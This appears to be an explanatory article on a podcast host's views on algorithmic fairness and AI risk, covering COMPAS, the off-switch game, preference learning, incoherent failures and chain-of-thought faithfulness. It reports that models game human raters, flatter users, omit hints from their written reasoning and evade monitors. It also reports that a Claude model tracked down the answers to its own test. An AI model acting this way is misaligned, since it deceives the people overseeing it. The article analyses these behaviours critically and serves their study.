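There are no reliable public figures for the size of the show's audience. Malone and Jaffe explained part of the reason in a June 2016 episode on how a podcast reaches its listeners. Apps fetch episodes through a feed, and the hosts could only guess from the downloads how many people were listening. An app may download an episode that nobody plays, and one person may download the same episode on two devices.

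Listeners seem to have liked the show, but the available evidence doesn't establish how many it had. Podnews, a podcast industry site, gives an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 656 ratings across four apps. Fans are more likely to rate a podcast, so that average probably overstates how much listeners in general liked it. After the show returned, it reached number 97 in Apple's technology chart in Great Britain on 10 June 2026 and number 100 in Canada on 5 May, according to My Podcast Data. It had therefore found some listeners again after more than five years away, but its audience size can't be worked out from a chart ranking.

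## What has she said about fairness and the risks of AI?

Malone has rarely set out her own views on fairness or AI risk. Most of the evidence comes from Linear Digressions, where she mainly explains other people's research or interviews them about it. No transcripts of the relevant episodes seem to be public, which leaves the episode notes, which are short and mostly unsigned.

### COMPAS and the data behind it

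On 7 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Malone and Jaffe released an episode about COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. According to the episode's notes on Podfriend, race isn't one of the program's inputs, but its predictions still differ for black and white offenders in a way that would push judges towards harsher sentences for black people.

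The hosts blamed this on the justice system, whose biases enter the data and lead to "a self-fulfilling prophecy" of harsher treatment. They didn't think a different metric or setting would fix the problem. Suppose 40% of released offenders in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would be 30% and 20%. A program that learns from those records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as riskier, although the true rates are the same. If the police respond by watching that neighbourhood more closely, the gap in the records grows.

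The dispute over COMPAS began with *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. They compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with police and court records for the next two years. Among people with no recorded new offence, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica didn't measure whether the scores changed anyone's sentence, so the hosts' point about judges needs other evidence.

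Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied the same year that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It argued that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that COMPAS passed this test. ProPublica's own figures partly support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended. Northpointe was comparing precision, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, while ProPublica was comparing the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flagged.

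Both sets of figures can be right because the recorded reoffending rates differ. For example, a tool could have 60% precision and 60% recall in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| People flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 17% |

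The tool is equally precise in both groups, but a person in group A who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. If r is the group's reoffending rate, the general relation is:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × r / (1 − r)

Flagging 40% of the non-reoffenders in group B as well, or 280 people, would equalise the false alarm rates. But even if the tool also caught all 300 reoffenders, its precision in group B would be only 52%, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in the two groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that an imperfect tool can't equalise precision, recall and false alarm rates at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate.

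The hosts' diagnosis therefore covers only part of the problem. Accurate data would remove the conflict only if biased policing created the whole difference in recorded rates. If some of the difference is real, perhaps because of poverty or earlier treatment by the courts, someone still has to decide which mistakes matter more, and the answer could depend on whether a high score leads to prison or to help finding a job.

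Zach Drake, a data scientist and doctoral candidate in criminology at George Mason University, contacted the hosts after hearing the episode, and they interviewed him the following week. They discussed misconceptions about race and crime statistics, how criminologists approach prediction models, and how to change policy when nobody fully understands what causes crime. The notes list those topics without his conclusions. In July, Todd Hendricks, another data scientist, discussed his work with the Stanford Open Policing dataset on the show. Both were responding to the hosts' interest in race and data science, but their views aren't evidence of Malone's, and neither is a five-minute message on algorithmic bias that Jaffe recorded alone on 5 June.

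### Machines that learn what people want

Two months before the COMPAS episode, the hosts interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, about his book *Human Compatible*. Russell worries that a very capable machine will pursue a fixed goal even when its designers have specified it badly. He proposes that designers instead program machines to work out what people want by observing their behaviour, according to Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, another interview about the book. He told Kurt Andersen in *the likelihood and risks of superintelligent machines* that the machine should also be uncertain about what people want.

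Uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine is considering an action and thinks there is a 70% chance that it would benefit its owner by 50 units and a 30% chance that it would cost the owner 50. The expected value of acting at once is:

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20

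If the machine waits and the owner stops the action only if it is harmful, the expected value is 0.7 × 50, or 35. So a machine that acts in its owner's interests does better by leaving the off switch alone. A machine that assigned the action a 100% chance of being good would gain nothing by waiting.

The argument assumes that the owner judges well. If the owner is wrong a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 35 − 50e, so the machine does better by ignoring the owner once e exceeds 30%. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what people want, since people smoke when they would rather quit and click on things they later regret.

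According to the episode notes, it is critical to think now about where AI might go, and Russell's proposal is something "we should study and try implementing now". This is one of the show's clearest statements in favour of work on AI safety, but it is unsigned and may only summarise Russell's views. The World Economic Forum later interviewed Russell about signing an open letter for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI, but nothing in the episode notes connects Malone with his position.

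When the podcast returned in February 2026, one of its first two episodes was about a practical way to learn people's wishes. The paper was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. The person chose the better clip. A neural network used these choices to learn a reward, a score for behaviour, and the program then practised to increase that score. If the predicted rewards of two clips are R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

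P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

People should therefore prefer a clip with a reward of 2 to a clip with a reward of 1 about 73% of the time. The researchers trained several reward networks and asked people mainly about pairs on which the networks disagreed, so that each answer provided more information.

With about 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

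The method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Language models trained this way can learn to flatter. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

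In the notes, alignment training is the stage that turns "a fancy autocomplete" into a chatbot that responds conversationally. This is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment, which is getting an AI system to do what people intend. The notes don't claim that the method solves that wider problem.

### The "hot mess" paper

The episode of 23 March 2026 was about how AI systems might fail if alignment doesn't work. According to its notes, the familiar thought experiment of a machine that single-mindedly turns the world into paperclips "might not be the AI risk we should actually lose sleep over", and a misaligned system may be more like someone who gets distracted by French poetry while running a nuclear power plant.

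The episode was about research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, published as *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave language models the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias and variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, it has high variance. In the simplest version, the total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and the researchers' measure of incoherence is the variance's share of it:

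incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures were. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

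According to the notes, longer reasoning "might actually make things worse". The paper only partly supports this. Incoherence rose sharply when a model happened to reason about a question for longer than it usually did, which may be a sign that it was struggling. When the researchers deliberately gave models more room to reason, coherence improved slightly.

A larger objection is that incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model gets better in every way. These numbers are invented:

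| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The larger model makes far fewer errors of both kinds, yet its incoherence is twice as high. Something similar happened with small networks trained on an artificial problem, where bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Most errors on a science test come from a lack of knowledge or a slip in reasoning, and they reveal little about whether a model would pursue a harmful goal if it had one. Single-minded failures could also cause most of the harm even if they are rare. The paper is good evidence that capable models can fail erratically, but much weaker evidence that people can stop worrying about the paperclip scenario, so Malone and Jaffe's "might" was appropriate.

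### Whether a model's reasoning is real

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. On 13 April, Malone and Jaffe asked whether this text describes how a model reached its answer or is a plausible story told afterwards, as some human explanations are. They had been interested in explaining predictions for years, and in May 2018 they spent two episodes on Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs.

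They discussed two papers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples. In some runs they arranged the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other grounds for the answer instead.

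Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to a question, sometimes pointing to a wrong answer, and looked for cases in which the model used it. Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and R1's in 39%.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates another way this can happen. A model is asked whether the product of the two smallest prime numbers is greater than their sum. It writes that 2 × 3 is 6 and that 2 + 3 is 23, then concludes that the answer is yes because 6 is greater than 5. The answer is right, but the model must have corrected the sum outside the written steps, so a reader who trusted those steps would misunderstand how it got there.

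Some critics may expect too much of written reasoning. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that discusses Turpin's study, points out that people also leave out many influences on their decisions, and that a complete list could be extremely long. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a full account, but it is less persuasive for the hint experiments, where one sentence would have been enough.

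Written reasoning may be more useful on harder tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can easily leave out a hint it doesn't need to reason about, but has more trouble hiding a plan it has to work out in writing. If so, the text could reveal a lot to someone checking for a complicated attack, even though it is a poor guide to why a model picked "(A)".

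The notes leave the hosts' question open. The research institute Amii was still asking it in *Unreliable narrators*, an explainer from July 2026.

Another episode that spring was about a Claude model that tracked down the answers to a test it was taking, which the notes call "equal parts impressive and unsettling". One more covered the trust and oversight that AI agents need when they can act in the real world, a subject the notes describe as unglamorous but critically important.

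### Her worry about relying on AI

The most personal statement is in the notes to the other episode of 14 February 2026. They are written in the first person and the feed credits Malone, so the words are almost certainly hers. She uses language models a lot, at work and at home, sometimes for things she already knows how to do. She worries that over time she will get lazier and "a little bit dumber", and wonders whether she could still do basic things, such as planning the week's meals, if the models went away.

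The paper she discussed was *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. In most examples, people said thinking took less effort with AI. The share ranged from 55% for evaluating information to 79% for understanding it. People who trusted the AI more on a task reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

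The survey can't show that AI weakens anyone's skills. It relied on people's own reports at one point in time, and people may reasonably think less about easy tasks on which the AI is reliable. Malone worries that people would later do worse without the tool, but putting in less effort now doesn't establish that.

A study of doctors comes closer to her question. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced an AI system to help find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Still, experienced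 specialists did worse at a familiar task without AI after their clinics had introduced it, so Malone's worry is reasonable.

### Extinction, timelines and regulation

Malone takes no position on extinction risk in the available notes, which run to late June 2026 and resume in November. The remark about paperclips comes closest, but it is a hedged introduction to someone else's paper.

She gives no date for human-level AI either. In March 2026 the show covered "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's essay arguing that methods that use more computing power keep beating those that rely on human expertise. According to the episode notes, people building AI products may see months of work become obsolete when a new model comes out, but the notes contain no forecast. In November Malone interviewed Jon Krohn, a data science educator, about how data scientists can stay relevant. According to the notes,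 Krohn cited charts from the research group METR in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months. The notes don't record whether Malone agreed with him about what the charts imply.

Malone came closest to stating a view on regulation in January 2019, when she and Jaffe discussed Microsoft's call for laws on facial recognition. Microsoft wanted, among other things, independent testing of the technology and limits on police use of it to track people in public. In the notes on My Podcast Data, the hosts wrote that the threats to privacy, fairness and freedom "are real", and that the technology was starting to outpace society's agreement about acceptable uses. They called Microsoft's arguments interesting and provocative but didn't endorse its proposals, and they acknowledged that listeners might be sceptical. A year later they discussed GDPR, the European Union's data protection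 law, but left the legal questions aside and talked about how a company can find and delete one person's records, and how a model can unlearn them.
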